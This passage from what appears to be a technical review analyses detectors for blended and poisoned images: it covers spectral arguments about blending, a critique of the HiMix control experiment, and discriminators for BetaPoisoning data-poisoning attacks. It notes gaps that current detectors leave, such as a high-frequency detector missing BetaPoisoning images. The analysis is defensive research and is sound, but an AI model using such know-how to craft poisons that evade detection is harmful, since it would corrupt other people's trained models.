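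Zeng and colleagues attribute the strong high frequencies in blends to combining two unrelated images, which can increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mixing alone doesn't seem sufficient, because a blend of two ordinary photographs should usually have weaker high frequencies than either one. If a pattern has an opacity of 0.2 and the photograph has a weight of 0.8, the photograph's power (its squared strength) at each frequency falls to 0.64 of what it was, and the pattern adds 0.04 of its own power. On average, the blend has more power than the photograph at a given frequency only if the pattern has over nine times as much there. The pattern in this experiment was Hello Kitty, a cartoon with hard outlines, which could well be that much stronger at the highest frequencies.

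The same calculation suggests that if this detector could find anything abnormal in a BetaPoisoning image at all, it would be too little fine detail rather than too much. An equal mixture of 30 photographs keeps about a thirtieth of their average power at high frequencies, since the blurry class average adds almost nothing there. A detector trained to flag excess fine detail would miss it. Another detector could be trained to flag the deficit, but it would have to distinguish poisons from out-of-focus photographs. No one has tried either detector on BetaPoisoning.

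### Whether detectors learn the traces of mixing

*HiMix* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a different field that at first seems relevant here. It trains a detector to recognise AI-generated images. Part of the training data consists of real images mixed with generated ones, and these mixtures are all labelled "fake". The detector might therefore learn to recognise mixing instead of the traces of a generator.

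To check whether the detector relies on the artefacts of mixing, the researchers mixed real images with other real images and labelled those mixtures "fake" instead. On the face dataset FaceForensics++, the detector then called 1.41% of genuine images fake, compared with 1.13% for the normal version. They conclude that it relies very little on these artefacts.

The test can't establish that, because its genuine images weren't mixed. A detector that recognised mixtures perfectly wouldn't flag unmixed photographs either, so its false alarm rate would be just as low. The control does show that training on mislabelled mixtures of real images did little harm to the detector's accuracy on unmixed ones. The control version caught fewer generated images, 79.56% compared with 94.76%.

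Most of the mixtures were also so lightly mixed that even a detector good at spotting ghosting would have had little to find. Zhou and colleagues normally draw the mixing proportion from a distribution that strongly favours the extremes. With that setting, nearly two thirds of the mixtures contain less than 1% of the second image, which changes no pixel by more than 3 out of 255.

Zeng and colleagues' detector is better evidence that a program can learn such traces, because it was trained partly on random blends and then detected blends that weren't in its training data. But it was also trained on blocks, shadows and noise, and it could have learned to detect a cartoon's hard edges from any of these.

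For BetaPoisoning itself, the closest thing to a test is a discriminator, a program that learns to tell poisons from genuine images. Gürsoy and colleagues developed one that identified the poisons with 99% accuracy on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy can overstate how well a filter works when poisons are rare. If they made up 20% of the images, a program that flagged nothing would be 80% accurate, but both results are well above that.

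Unlike the filters based on distance, the discriminator could have learned to recognise haze, but it could equally have learned that the poisons lie near a class average. Its accuracy doesn't show which. The lower score on photographs fits either explanation, since small photographs are often soft already and their classes overlap more than digits do. One test would be to give the discriminator blurred genuine photographs and mixtures of a few images that lie further from the average, and see which it flags.
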